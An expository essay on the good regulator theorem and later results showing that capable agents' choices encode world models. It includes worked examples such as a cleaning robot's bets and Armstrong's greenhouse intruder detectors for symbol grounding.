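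Virgo, Biehl and McGregor give the example of a machine that counts how many more heads than tails it has received. An observer can interpret it as working out which of two coins someone is tossing, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that does so 25% of the time. If the coins are equally likely at the start, a count of 2 means there is a 90% probability that the first coin is being tossed. Another machine stores the numbers of heads and tails separately. The observer can give it the same interpretation by looking only at the difference between the two numbers, or can interpret it as estimating the bias of a single coin that might have any bias. Nothing in the machine's dynamics determines which interpretation is correct. However, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor show that many machines have only trivial interpretations. A machine with finitely many states can have a nontrivial one only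 if some changes of state are impossible.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) added goals and actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard description of a problem in which an agent must act without seeing the whole state of its environment. A system counts as solving one if an observer can attribute consistent beliefs to it, and if its actions are the best ones given those beliefs.

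Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, then connected these beliefs to the models of control theory. If a controller copies the dynamics of the outside world, each of its internal states corresponds to a set of outside states, and an observer can treat that set as what the controller believes. The earlier three-state counter, for instance, believes that S is 2 whenever it stands at 2. These beliefs never overlap, because each outside state corresponds to only one controller state, whereas the thermostat can have beliefs that overlap at 2 and 3 degrees. The controller also doesn't use its observations while regulation is perfect. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that control theory's definition of a model is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view. The embodied-agent theorem removes this restriction and no longer requires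 the controller to observe the whole system it controls.

### The free energy principle

The theorem also resembles part of the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which holds that a system's internal states encode beliefs about its surroundings. Some versions rely on a "synchronisation map", which pairs the average internal state with the average external state for each state of the system's sensors. Each internal state in the map then represents a bell curve of external states centred on the one it is paired with. For example, if the outside air averages 20 degrees when the skin is at a certain temperature, then the average internal state at that skin temperature encodes a belief that the air is at about 20 degrees.

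Virgo and colleagues see a similarity between this map and their belief map, but they don't know whether the two are precisely related. The first arises from a stationary state, in which the long-run frequencies of all the variables have settled down, while theirs arises from a closed set. Their paper began partly as an attempt to see what remained without Friston's approximations and technical assumptions.

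Finding one is difficult for several reasons. The free energy principle deals with continuous time and approximate inference, and Virgo, Biehl and McGregor did not know whether the beliefs it attributes to an agent satisfy any consistency condition like theirs. It also derives those beliefs from the agent's actual surroundings and, as McGregor and colleagues point out, researchers who use it tend to look for a single privileged set of beliefs. Under the 2025 theorem, an observer can choose among many sets, including beliefs about an environment the agent has never been in.

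### What the theorem gains and gives up

The theorem covers far more regulators than Conant and Ashby's did. The agent may see only part of its environment, need not be as simple as possible, and succeeds by meeting a goal instead of by keeping entropy low. It may also regulate only itself. An observer can attribute beliefs about the surroundings to a lizard that keeps its body temperature within bounds, though these beliefs might be as trivial as those attributed to a doorstop. The attributed beliefs can also be false, a possibility that made no sense for the 1970 mapping.

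"Every good regulator" is still a strict phrase, because a good regulator must never leave the good set. Suppose the heater occasionally fails, so that the room cools by a degree when it should have warmed. Even if failures are rare, enough of them in a row will cool the room to 0 degrees. The goal of 1 to 4 degrees then has no regulating set, and the theorem does not apply. Virgo and colleagues say that one could easily extend their result to systems in which several things *might* happen next, but this would not help here, because the room might still get too cold. They consider an extension to probabilities less obvious. The 1970 theorem has a similar gap because it covers only optimal regulators.

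The larger drawback is that the model is no longer a property of the regulator alone. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), which applies the theorem in another setting, lists as an improvement that the model is now an observer's interpretation and not an intrinsic representation. Whether this is an improvement depends on the question being asked. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes two readings of the claim that an organism has a model: as a useful description of its behaviour, or as a claim about its internal organisation, which needs evidence. The theorem establishes that a useful description of behaviour is always available, but Conant and Ashby's claim about the brain concerned its internal organisation.

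Virgo and colleagues consider several ways to remove the observer. One could study every possible boundary, goal and regulating set at once, or find a numerical score that ranks some choices above others. Biology might also single out one goal as fundamental, for example by letting the good set contain all the states in which the organism still exists. None of these proposals has yet been turned into a theorem. An appeal to survival would help little with the thermostat, which survives equally well at any temperature from 0 to 5. With that goal and the largest regulating set, an observer would attribute to it no belief about the temperature.

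## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

An observer who attributes beliefs to a thermostat also chooses which goal to attribute to it, and that choice affects which beliefs she finds. She has much less freedom with an agent that can pursue many goals on request. In the three-state example, where Z = (S + R) mod 3, the three entries of the policy R = −S do not reveal the nine entries in the table of outcomes. But if the regulator can hold the outcome at 0, 1 or 2 on request, it has three policies, R = −S, R = 1 − S and R = 2 − S, with nine entries between them. Anyone who knows these policies and their goals, and knows that the regulator always succeeds, can fill in the whole table without ever observing the system. For example, if the regulator outputs 1 when S is 0 and the goal is 1, then an output of 1 in that state must lead to the outcome 1.

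Since 2024, several theorems have extended this idea to agents that make mistakes in environments that involve chance. Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, which covers only the best and simplest regulators, they apply to agents that do well enough at enough tasks.

### Adapting to a changed environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent with a single utility function in an environment that may change in many ways. A causal model of the environment has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and specifies the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, it predicts what will happen if someone intervenes to set a variable's value.

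The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy:

$$\text{regret} = E[U \mid \text{best policy}] - E[U \mid \text{agent's policy}]$$

Richens and Everitt require the agent to have low regret after every local intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no practice in the new conditions.

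The proof uses the mixtures at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose the trader's rain insurance costs 0.5 and covers a loss of 1, it rains on 20% of days, and she has not seen the sky. Someone announces that he will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain becomes q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches 0.5 when q = 0.375. An outsider who sees her start buying at that value can work backwards to the original 20%.

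Her decisions can also reveal what causes what. Low air pressure and a low barometer reading might predict rain equally well on ordinary days. If someone pushes the barometer's needle down by hand, rain becomes no more likely, and she still switches at 0.375 as long as she knows the needle was pushed. If someone lowers the pressure itself, the chance of rain rises to, say, 40%, and she switches at about 0.17. The outsider can conclude that the pressure, not the needle, affects the rain.

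Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks of this kind, the best decisions under all these mixtures determine the causal model of every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but not its average. If the agent has some regret, the outsider recovers an approximate model. This model may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

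Richens and Everitt (2024) describe their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. It avoids the trivial cases, since a regulator that always does the same thing would have high regret after some change. But assuming low regret under interventions is very strong. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, concede that it is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model to begin with". The 2024 theorem also requires that the agent's decision not affect the environmental variables on which its utility depends. This fits the 1970 scheme, in which the regulator R does not affect the system S, but it excludes agents whose actions change the situation they face next.

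### Goals with several steps

The 2025 theorem covers agents of that excluded kind. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. The next state depends on the current state and the agent's output, with probabilities that don't change over time. The agent has at least two possible outputs and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of outputs.

A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states or produce a certain output, either now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal can be a sequence of simple goals or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine by a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

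The agent has a maximum failure rate, δ. For every goal up to a given depth,

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\text{policies}} P(\text{success})$$

If the best policy would repair the machine or find the engineer half the time and δ is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. Because this requirement is relative to the best policy's success rate, an agent can meet it on a nearly impossible goal while almost always failing.

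### One probability, worked through

Suppose a cleaning robot often gets stuck on a doormat. When it pushes forward at the edge of the mat, it gets over with probability p = 0.3. An outsider who doesn't know p gives the robot a choice between two ways to succeed:

- beep first, then push at the mat ten times in all, getting over it at most k times
- flash a light first, then push at the mat ten times in all, getting over it more than k times.

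The robot can't influence how many pushes work. Its only real decision is whether to beep or flash, which amounts to a bet on p.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | flash |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | flash |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | flash |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | beep |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | beep |

The outsider starts with k = 0 and raises it until the robot first beeps. For the best possible robot this happens at k = 3, and dividing k by the number of pushes gives an estimate of 0.3. The outsider only needs to see the robot's first action each time. The threshold k has the same function as the insurer's price in the trader example, where the price at which the trader stopped buying revealed her posterior.

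A worse robot's choices give a less precise estimate. If δ = 0.5, the robot may choose the worse branch whenever that branch has at least half the chance of the better one. This is true at k = 2 and k = 3, so the robot may first beep at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the same robot must first beep between 28 and 32.

### The error bound

Let N be the number of successes in n pushes, and k* the threshold at which the robot first beeps. It flashed at k* − 1, so the failure bound implies that

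$$P(N \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}, \qquad P(N \le k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}$$

If δ is zero, both right-hand sides are one half and k* is a median of N. Otherwise k* can lie further from the middle, but it can't be so far out that almost no probability lies beyond it. Chebyshev's one-sided inequality makes this exact: the probability of a value at least t standard deviations above the mean, or at least t below it, is no more than 1/(1 + t²). Hence t² is at most 1/(1 − δ). The standard deviation of N is √(np(1 − p)), so dividing by n gives

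$$\left|\frac{k^*}{n} - p\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n(1-\delta)}}$$

Each push adds two steps to the goal, one to reach the mat and push and one for the result, and the first action adds another, so n pushes need a goal of depth 2n + 1. For p = 0.3 the bound takes these values:

| Pushes | Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.14 |
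| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

The errors can be much smaller than the bound. With δ = 0.5, the estimate in the doormat example was off by at most 0.1 for 10 pushes and 0.02 for 100.

As long as δ is below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer. Even an agent with a high failure rate must therefore encode an accurate model if the bound holds for long enough goals. Repeating the procedure for every state, output and next state recovers the whole table of transition probabilities.

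Rare events are an exception, because a small absolute error can still be a large relative one. If the robot has a 0.1% chance of falling downstairs at each push, the best bet for 100 pushes is that it will never fall. The same is true at 0.6%, so the robot need not distinguish between the two chances, even though its owner might care a great deal about the difference.

### Agents with only immediate goals

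Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next step does not need a world model. To reach a given set of states at the next step, it only has to know which output is most likely to get it there. Any choices it makes would also be optimal in an environment where all outputs have the same effect, and in such an environment any given transition could have any probability from 0 to 1. The agent's choices therefore put no limits on any single transition probability.

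The agent's choices still show how the outputs rank by their chance of success. If the robot pushes rather than reverses to get over the mat, pushing must be at least as likely to work. In the three-state example, the ranking was enough to recover the whole table because nothing was random and the regulator always succeeded.

Given enough different prices, the trader's one-step decisions revealed her posterior exactly, so the number of steps is not what matters most here. The goals in the 2025 theorem have no prices, since the agent either succeeds or fails. Repeating a transition many times instead provides a scale for measuring its probability.

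### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 outputs, where each output in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount. They used a simpler procedure, which asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. For example, a robot that prefers two successes in a row to ten failures in a row reveals that p² is at least (1 − p)¹⁰. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included these:

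| Steps of training | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More training made the recovered world model more accurate throughout, but longer goals helped only up to a point. Presumably the remaining error came from the agent's own mistaken beliefs, which longer goals only revealed more precisely.

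All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked because their average performance was good. However, the agents were model-based, meaning that each one learned a table of transition probabilities and used it to calculate its answers. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model known to exist using only the agent's choices, but it does not test whether an agent trained without a model would turn out to have one.

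### Random choices and average performance

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is necessary for this method because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between beeping and flashing would have a failure rate of at most one half on every such goal, but its choices would contain no information about p. Below the limit, the outsider looks for the threshold at which the robot starts to beep more often than it flashes. The bound is looser than for a robot that never randomises. For example, with p = 0.3, 100 pushes and δ = 0.2, it is about 0.08 instead of 0.05.

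Cifuentes also proves that much simpler goals are enough. The two branches in the doormat example together cover all 1,024 possible sequences of ten successes and failures, but choices between one run of successes and one run of failures, as in the experiment, recover p with an error that shrinks roughly as (log n)/n. For a fixed failure rate above zero, this error shrinks faster than the original bound.

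In practice, though, an agent couldn't learn to choose correctly between the simpler goals by trial and error. With p = 0.3, the chance of 100 failures in a row is about 3 in 10 quadrillion, so an agent could choose correctly between that and 30 successes in a row without ever achieving its goal. The original goals don't have this problem, because one of the two branches always has at least an even chance.

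*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on average performance, which is closer to what the experiment measured. If one side of a bet has an 85% chance and the other 15%, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can choose the wrong side at most 12% of the time. If the chances are 52% and 48%, it can choose the wrong side every time and still have a failure rate below 0.08. One-sided bets therefore provide most of the information, and they are enough to bound the average error of the recovered model.

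One part of this bound shrinks as the goals get longer, but another part is proportional to the average failure rate and does not shrink, unlike the bound in the 2025 theorem. An agent might know nothing about a tenth of the transitions and still do well on average, however long the goals are.

A recovered table of transitions is also a weaker causal model than the one in the 2024 theorem. If the state includes both the air pressure and the barometer reading, the table shows how likely each combination is at the next step, but not which one causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Nayebi adds that the table does not determine what would have happened on a particular occasion. It gives the chances of getting over the mat by pushing and by reversing, but if a push has just failed,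 it does not show whether reversing would have worked that time.

### When the agent cannot see the state

Richens and colleagues did not determine what an agent has to learn if it sees only part of its environment. Cifuentes and Nayebi give quite different answers.

Cifuentes proves that the outsider can still recover the transition probabilities, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Suppose the cleaning robot has no working sensors. If it moves at random for long enough, it will push at the mat ten times, and the chance that at most three pushes work is still 65%. A blind robot can therefore do as well as any other by choosing the right first action and then moving at random, although it may reach its goal without detecting that it has.

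Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. The result depends on defining the goals by states the agent can't see and on giving the agent unlimited time, and the result might fail if slow success counted for less. If the goals were defined only by what the agent observes, the blind robot would not need to know p. The case also shows that the theorem has little to do with learning. The robot can't have discovered p through its sensors, so a designer must have supplied p or the right answers.

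Nayebi sets tests about observations instead. Each test specifies a sequence of outputs and a set of possible observations, and the agent bets on whether what it observes after those outputs will fall in that set. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so an outsider can't expect to recover the hidden states. But if two histories call for different bets and leave the agent's memory in the same state, the agent will do badly after at least one of them, as in one half of Wentworth's memory theorem. Nayebi concludes that an agent with low average regret must keep such histories distinct in memory, even if its decisions aren't optimal. The result covers only the distinctions that the tests check.

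### Information an agent contains and information it uses

None of these theorems shows that an agent *uses* a world model. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes one, not that the agent plans with it.

One version of the cleaning robot stores the number 0.3 and uses it to calculate its answer to each bet. Another has a list with "flash" for k = 0, 1 and 2 and "beep" for anything higher. They behave identically, so the outsider recovers the same estimate of p from both, but only the first robot uses that estimate. Changing its number to 0.6 would change its answers to several bets together, whereas changing one entry in the second robot's list would affect only one bet.

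Like the trader, the agent could store either probabilities or plans, and the information is the same either way. The best argument for storing probabilities is that they take less memory. The experiment's environment has 2,000 combinations of state, output and next state. With 50 attempts at each, a list of answers would need about 100,000 entries for these bets alone, and more for other goals. An agent with limited memory would do better to store the probabilities and calculate the answers from them. A very general agent is therefore likely to have a usable model, but the theorems do not prove this, because they put no limit on memory.

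Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) also connect regulation with compression in *A “Good” Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*. They propose that a good regulator contains a compressed representation of its whole system, and that AI designers could use the 1970 theorem as a guide to building world models. They aim to recast the theorem rather than strengthen it, and they add no proof that a capable agent must have such a representation. They also describe the match between regulator and system as one-to-one, which the 1970 theorem does not require and which is hard to reconcile with compression. However, they question how closely a regulator can match its system. In one of their examples, signals from the system build up and reach the regulator in unpredictable bursts, like avalanches in a sandpile, and the regulator recovers only if there is enough time between bursts.

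Richens and colleagues draw two further conclusions from their theorem. The first is that a capable network's activations, the numbers it computes while running, must contain a world model because they determine its choices. But the procedure gives the agent one goal at a time, and the activations for each goal need only determine the response to that goal. The robot with the list isn't using an estimate of p when it looks up a single entry. The information might exist only in the network's responses to many goals taken together. To find out, researchers would have to change something inside the network and see whether its other choices change to match, as some have tried with language models.

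The second conclusion is that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. This is right if it means that every general agent must contain the information in a world model. But "model-free" usually refers to a training method, and the theorem does not compare training methods. A model-free method might still be the easiest way to reach a policy from which an outsider could extract a model. The title of the proceedings version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), is easier to misread because "need" can suggest that the agent uses the model, and an agent may contain information that it never uses.

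The recovered probabilities depend less on an observer than the beliefs one can attribute to a thermostat do, because anyone can check them against the environment. However, the outsider has to state the goals in terms of particular states, and the agent has to respond to those terms correctly. If the robot took "getting over the mat" to mean reaching the kitchen, the outsider would infer the chance of reaching the kitchen from its bets but enter it in the table as the chance of getting over the mat.

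## Armstrong's argument from control to grounded symbols

The outsider who inferred the cleaning robot's beliefs from its bets had to assume that the robot meant the same thing as she did by "getting over the mat". Stuart Armstrong's account is about this link between something inside an agent and something outside it. He developed the account in online essays from 2018 onwards, but didn't bring in the good regulator theorem until 2021.

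### A symbol within a set of environments

Armstrong thought people had worked too much on how symbols might in theory be grounded, and too little on whether a particular symbol is well grounded for a particular concept. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018), he proposed a solution he called "derisively simple". An agent's internal variable is a symbol for a feature of the world, within a set of environments, if and only if knowing the variable lets one predict the feature well in those environments. He suggested measuring this either by the mutual information between the variable and the feature, or by how little uncertainty about the feature remains once the variable is known.

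Armstrong's definition includes a set of environments because people argue about understanding by describing different cases. Someone who thinks that a thermostat has beliefs about temperature describes a case in which its internal state follows the temperature. A sceptic describes a case in which it does not, and concludes that the thermostat never understood temperature. On Armstrong's definition, both can be right about their own cases, because the thermostat's variable is a symbol for temperature within the first set of environments but not within a larger set that includes the sceptic's.

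Armstrong's example is a neural network that learns to sort pictures of black cats from pictures of white dogs. Its output predicts species and colour equally well, so within the training pictures it is a symbol for both "cat" and "black". He says it makes no sense to ask which of the two it really stands for, since the words pick out the same things in those pictures. Only a black dog or a white cat can separate the two meanings. Suppose the network has learned colour, and that cats and dogs are equally common. In training, its output carries 1 bit about species and 1 bit about colour. If one picture in ten shows a black dog or a white cat, the information about species falls to 0.53 bits, and if half do, it falls to zero. The information about colour stays at 1 bit in both cases.

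Armstrong later worked on how an AI system should extend a concept to cases unlike the ones it learned from. For example, a system that recognises hot dogs might encounter a new combination of sausage and bread. He discusses this work in AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

The definition leaves some details open, including how to score rare features. If an intruder enters a building on one night in a thousand, the initial uncertainty about intruders is only 0.011 bits. Even a perfect alarm therefore scores badly on Armstrong's first measure, its mutual information with intruders, while a broken alarm that never sounds scores well on his second, the uncertainty that remains about them. Dividing the mutual information by the initial uncertainty solves this, because the perfect alarm then scores 100% and the broken one scores zero.

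Another question is whether the person making the prediction knows which environment she is in. Suppose two buildings have the same intruder alarm, but one is wired backwards, so it sounds only when nobody is there. If intruders come half the time, each alarm carries 1 bit of information about its own building. But someone who hears an alarm without knowing which building it is in learns nothing about whether there is an intruder. Armstrong's definition is more demanding, and more useful, if the same way of reading the variable has to work in every environment in the set.

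### From a door alarm to a superintelligent robot

Armstrong first applied the definition to thermostats. In a laboratory, a thermostat's internal variable follows the temperature closely. In ordinary life, someone might leave the thermometer in the sun or swap the wire that connects it to the thermostat. The variable still follows the current in the wire, so Armstrong concluded that the thermostat measures current rather than temperature. A person trying to report the temperature would move the thermometer into the shade. A clever enough opponent could fool the person too, but Armstrong noted that the person, unlike the thermostat, could correct the mistake if someone explained the trick.

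In 2019 Armstrong switched to the example of a greenhouse that is supposed to be empty, because people are much better at noticing other people than at judging temperature. The feature is whether an intruder is inside, and five agents try to detect one.

| Agent | What it responds to | What could fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Door alarm | a break in a circuit when the door opens | an intruder who uses a window, or wind that opens the door |
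| Heat camera | a warm shape of about human size | paint on the lens that blocks infrared, or a bear |
| Guard who looks in now and then | the sight of a person | a disguise as a table |
| Resourceful person with time and money | guards, cameras, alarms, crowds of onlookers | manipulation that suits this person's character |
| Superintelligent robot | all of these, used with better judgement | a still more capable opponent |

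A careless burglar would set off all five. As the burglars get cleverer, the simpler agents fail first, so the later agents' internal variables match the feature in more environments. These sets of environments are not strictly nested, because a burglar who sprays the camera and then walks in through the door gets past the camera but sets off the door alarm. Armstrong added that for any computable agent, even the robot, there are highly contrived environments in which it is wrong and the door alarm is right. He concluded that no symbol is perfectly grounded, but claimed that the later agents are right in a set of environments that is much more probable, given what we know about the world.

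He gave no figures, but it is easy to work some out for the door alarm. Suppose intruders come on half of all nights and only intruders open the door. If they all use the door, the alarm carries 1 bit about intruders, which is everything there is to know. If half of them use a window instead, the alarm sounds on a quarter of nights, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. It is always silent when there is no intruder, and when there is one it sounds half the time, so knowing about the intruder leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits about the alarm:

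$$I(\text{alarm};\text{intruder}) = 0.81 - 0.5 = 0.31 \text{ bits}$$

The alarm still follows the circuit perfectly and carries 0.81 bits about it, which is again all there is to know. This agrees with Armstrong's view that if the alarm's variable means anything, its meaning is closer to "the circuit is broken" than to "there is an intruder". As long as every intruder used the door, the figures fit both meanings equally well.

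Armstrong warned that before we conclude that an agent doesn't understand a concept in a strange environment, we should check that the concept has a clear meaning there. For example, "good" applies fairly clearly to people, but there is more than one way to extend it to agents that aren't human.

### Who chooses the variables

One reader of the 2018 essay did not see how Armstrong's argument solved the grounding problem. The reader objected that by starting from variables, Armstrong had assumed that the gap between symbols and meaning was already bridged. A child understands cups by using them long before learning the word "cup", and the word is arbitrary, since any sound would do if people agreed on it. In the reader's view, the gap is bridged when a word becomes attached to an existing meaning, and that meaning doesn't have the form of an abstract variable.

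Part of this objection rests on a narrow idea of what a variable is. Under Armstrong's definition, any pattern in the child's brain that reliably differs when a cup is within reach counts as a symbol for the cup, even if it is nothing like a word. But the definition also covers many other things, including patterns in the child's retina, which few people would call symbols.

The objection is stronger when applied to who chooses the internal variable and the feature, because the definition tests the link between them only after somebody has picked out both. Armstrong acknowledged at the end of his essay that this problem was unresolved, and he returned to it in *Finding the variables* (2019).

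Armstrong first required features to have simple definitions that make sense without any reference to the agent's internal variable. Without this requirement, one can almost always find something outside the agent that correlates perfectly with a given internal variable. If there is a waterfall near the greenhouse, one could list every state of the water at moments when the guard believes there is an intruder, and define a feature as "the waterfall is in one of the listed states". The guard's belief would then be an excellent symbol for this feature. Armstrong, who credits the waterfall argument to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, replied that this correlation comes entirely from how the feature is defined.

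Choosing the internal variable raises the opposite problem. A superintelligence with access to everything a person senses could estimate the temperature far better than the person can. Its estimate is a function of the person's internal state, so it would count as an internal variable with a very high correlation, even though the person has no access to it. Armstrong concluded that one should not choose the internal variable by picking the one with the highest correlation, and warned that the method fails if correlation is used to choose the variables. In a computer program, one could instead use the variables that the programmer named. In a person, one could look for brain activity that occurs when someone asks "are you feeling hot?" and the answer is yes. After choosing both variables on grounds other than correlation, one can measure how well they correlate.

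This makes the definition a usable test, but much of the reader's point still holds, because the names in a program and the answer to a question in English both come from people who already have meaningful words.

### The argument of 2021

When Armstrong came across the good regulator theorem, he saw in it a reason why the greenhouse agents line up as they do. He acknowledged that the theorem has many mathematical caveats. He also noted that its idea of a good regulator includes being as simple as possible, and proposed an informal extension: every *decent* regulator of a system must *include* a model of that system. Set out in steps, his argument is roughly this:

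1. An agent that controls a system well must include a model of it.
2. A more capable agent keeps control in more environments, including those where an opponent tries to fool it, so it needs a better model.
3. A better model ties the agent's internal variable to the relevant feature in more environments.
4. An internal variable that is tied to a feature in this way is a grounded symbol for it.

It follows that more capable agents have better grounded symbols. The door alarm has a trivial model that only maps "circuit broken" to "sound the alarm". The robot needs a model of the many ways an intruder might try to fool it and how to detect each one, so its internal variable tracks the presence of an intruder very closely.

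Armstrong then suggested that one could define greater intelligence as the better use of better models. A thief with a better model of the greenhouse, the robot's internal variable and the world around them would know exactly where to apply a little force. A less intelligent thief could still succeed, but would need much more force because they wouldn't know where the robot is vulnerable.

This last remark is a difficulty for the argument, because it means that an agent with enough power needs no model. The owner of the greenhouse could replace the guard with a metre of concrete on every side. The concrete would keep intruders out in a far wider range of environments than any guard could, though nothing in it varies with whether an intruder is trying to get in. The argument looks more secure when the task is to *detect* intruders, as in Armstrong's example, but a theorem about control adds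 little in that case. A detector succeeds when its output matches the feature, so it is close to true by definition that better detectors have better matching variables.

### From outputs to internal variables

The 1970 theorem does not establish that an agent must include a model, because it concerns only the regulator's output, R. Grounding, as Armstrong defines it, concerns variables inside the agent. Like Armstrong, Conant and Ashby read more into the theorem than it proves. They wrote after their proof that successful regulation implies that "a sufficiently similar model must have been built", either on purpose or in the course of improving the regulator.

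Armstrong's extension also replaces the best regulators with decent ones, which the 1970 proof does not cover. However, a different theorem does. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compare controllers that respond to the state of a system with "open-loop" controllers, which act without any information about it, like a hand brake. They prove that a controller can outdo every open-loop controller only to the extent that it has information about the system. If S is the state before the controller acts and Z is the state afterwards, then

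$$H(S) - H(Z) \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(S;R)$$

The left side is the reduction in entropy that the controller achieves. The first term on the right is the largest reduction that any open-loop controller could achieve, from any starting distribution.

A garage door has a single button that opens it if it is closed and closes it if it is open. (Touchette and Lloyd use an abstract version of this, a bit that the controller can either flip or leave alone.) The door is equally likely to be open or closed. Pressing the button without seeing the door doesn't reduce this uncertainty, and neither does leaving it alone, so the open-loop term is zero. A controller that always gets the door closed removes 1 bit of entropy and therefore needs 1 bit of information. A controller that gets it closed nine times in ten removes 0.53 bits and needs at least 0.53 bits of information.

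*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025), a guide to the theorem, illustrates Armstrong's terms "force" and "model" with ways of keeping out noise. Earplugs work without any information about the sound, so they rely on force, as the concrete does. Noise-cancelling headphones do better by measuring the sound and producing its inverse. They rely on a model, because their internal state contains a lot of information about the sound.

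The bound still applies only to the controller's output, but one can extend it to the controller's internal state using the standard result that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If all the controller's information about S passes through an internal state before reaching R, that state must carry at least as much information about S as R does. In the garage example, a controller that leaves the door closed nine times in ten must have an internal state that carries at least 0.53 bits about the door. This is close to what Armstrong wanted from the 1970 theorem, although neither he nor Touchette and Lloyd put it this way.

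However, it applies to the whole internal state, while Armstrong's definition is about a single variable. Suppose a detector tosses a coin every night and stores the result. It also stores its verdict on whether there is an intruder, but reverses the verdict first if the coin landed tails. If intruders come half the time, neither stored item carries any information about them, but together they carry 1 bit. The detector could use both items to sound its alarm exactly when there is an intruder. Whether it contains a grounded symbol depends on whether we count "the verdict, corrected for the coin" as one of its variables. Armstrong tried to settle that question in *Finding the variables*.

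Having a lot of information does not guarantee good control either. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a game in which a computer picks a random string of five bits and the player enters another. If the two strings match, the computer outputs five zeros, and otherwise it outputs its own string. A player who sees the computer's string can match it every time, which reduces the output's entropy from 5 bits to zero, while a player who can't see it can reduce the entropy only to 4.94 bits. But a player who sees the string and always enters its exact opposite has all 5 bits of information and doesn't reduce the entropy, which is worse than the best a player can do without seeing the string.

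### What an optimal memory must contain

Armstrong later added a link to Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, which reaches a stronger conclusion about internal variables. Under Wentworth's conditions, an optimal regulator's memory, M, takes different values for any two observations that produce different posteriors. Wentworth does not discuss grounding, but a statement about mutual information follows from his theorem in a few lines.

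If M separates all the posteriors, then anyone who knows M, and knows which observations lead to it, also knows the posterior. The uncertainty about S that remains is then the same as if they knew the observation X itself, so H(S|M) = H(S|X). Subtracting both sides from H(S) gives

$$I(S;M) = I(S;X)$$

M therefore keeps all the information that X has about S. No memory could keep more, because the regulator has only X to work from. This holds even if M is larger than it needs to be.

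The trader with the rain insurance shows how much depends on the tasks. Her initial uncertainty about the rain is 0.93 bits, and her three notes carry 0.28 bits of information about it. The table compares these notes with the smallest memory she would need if the insurer always charged the same price.

| Prices the insurer may charge | Notes she needs | Size of memory in bits | Information about rain in bits |
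|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 only | 2 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 or 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.28 |

At a price of 0.1 she should buy the insurance whatever the sky looks like, so she needs no memory at all.

The trader makes the best possible decisions in every row, so skill doesn't explain why her memory contains more about the rain in the lower rows. It contains more because she has to be ready for more tasks. The claim that capability brings grounding is therefore false if "capable" means performing one task very well. It is much more plausible if "capable" means able to perform many different tasks, which the theorems about general agents also require. Even then, the claim holds only for features that affect what the agent should do, which is why the trader's notes leave out frost.

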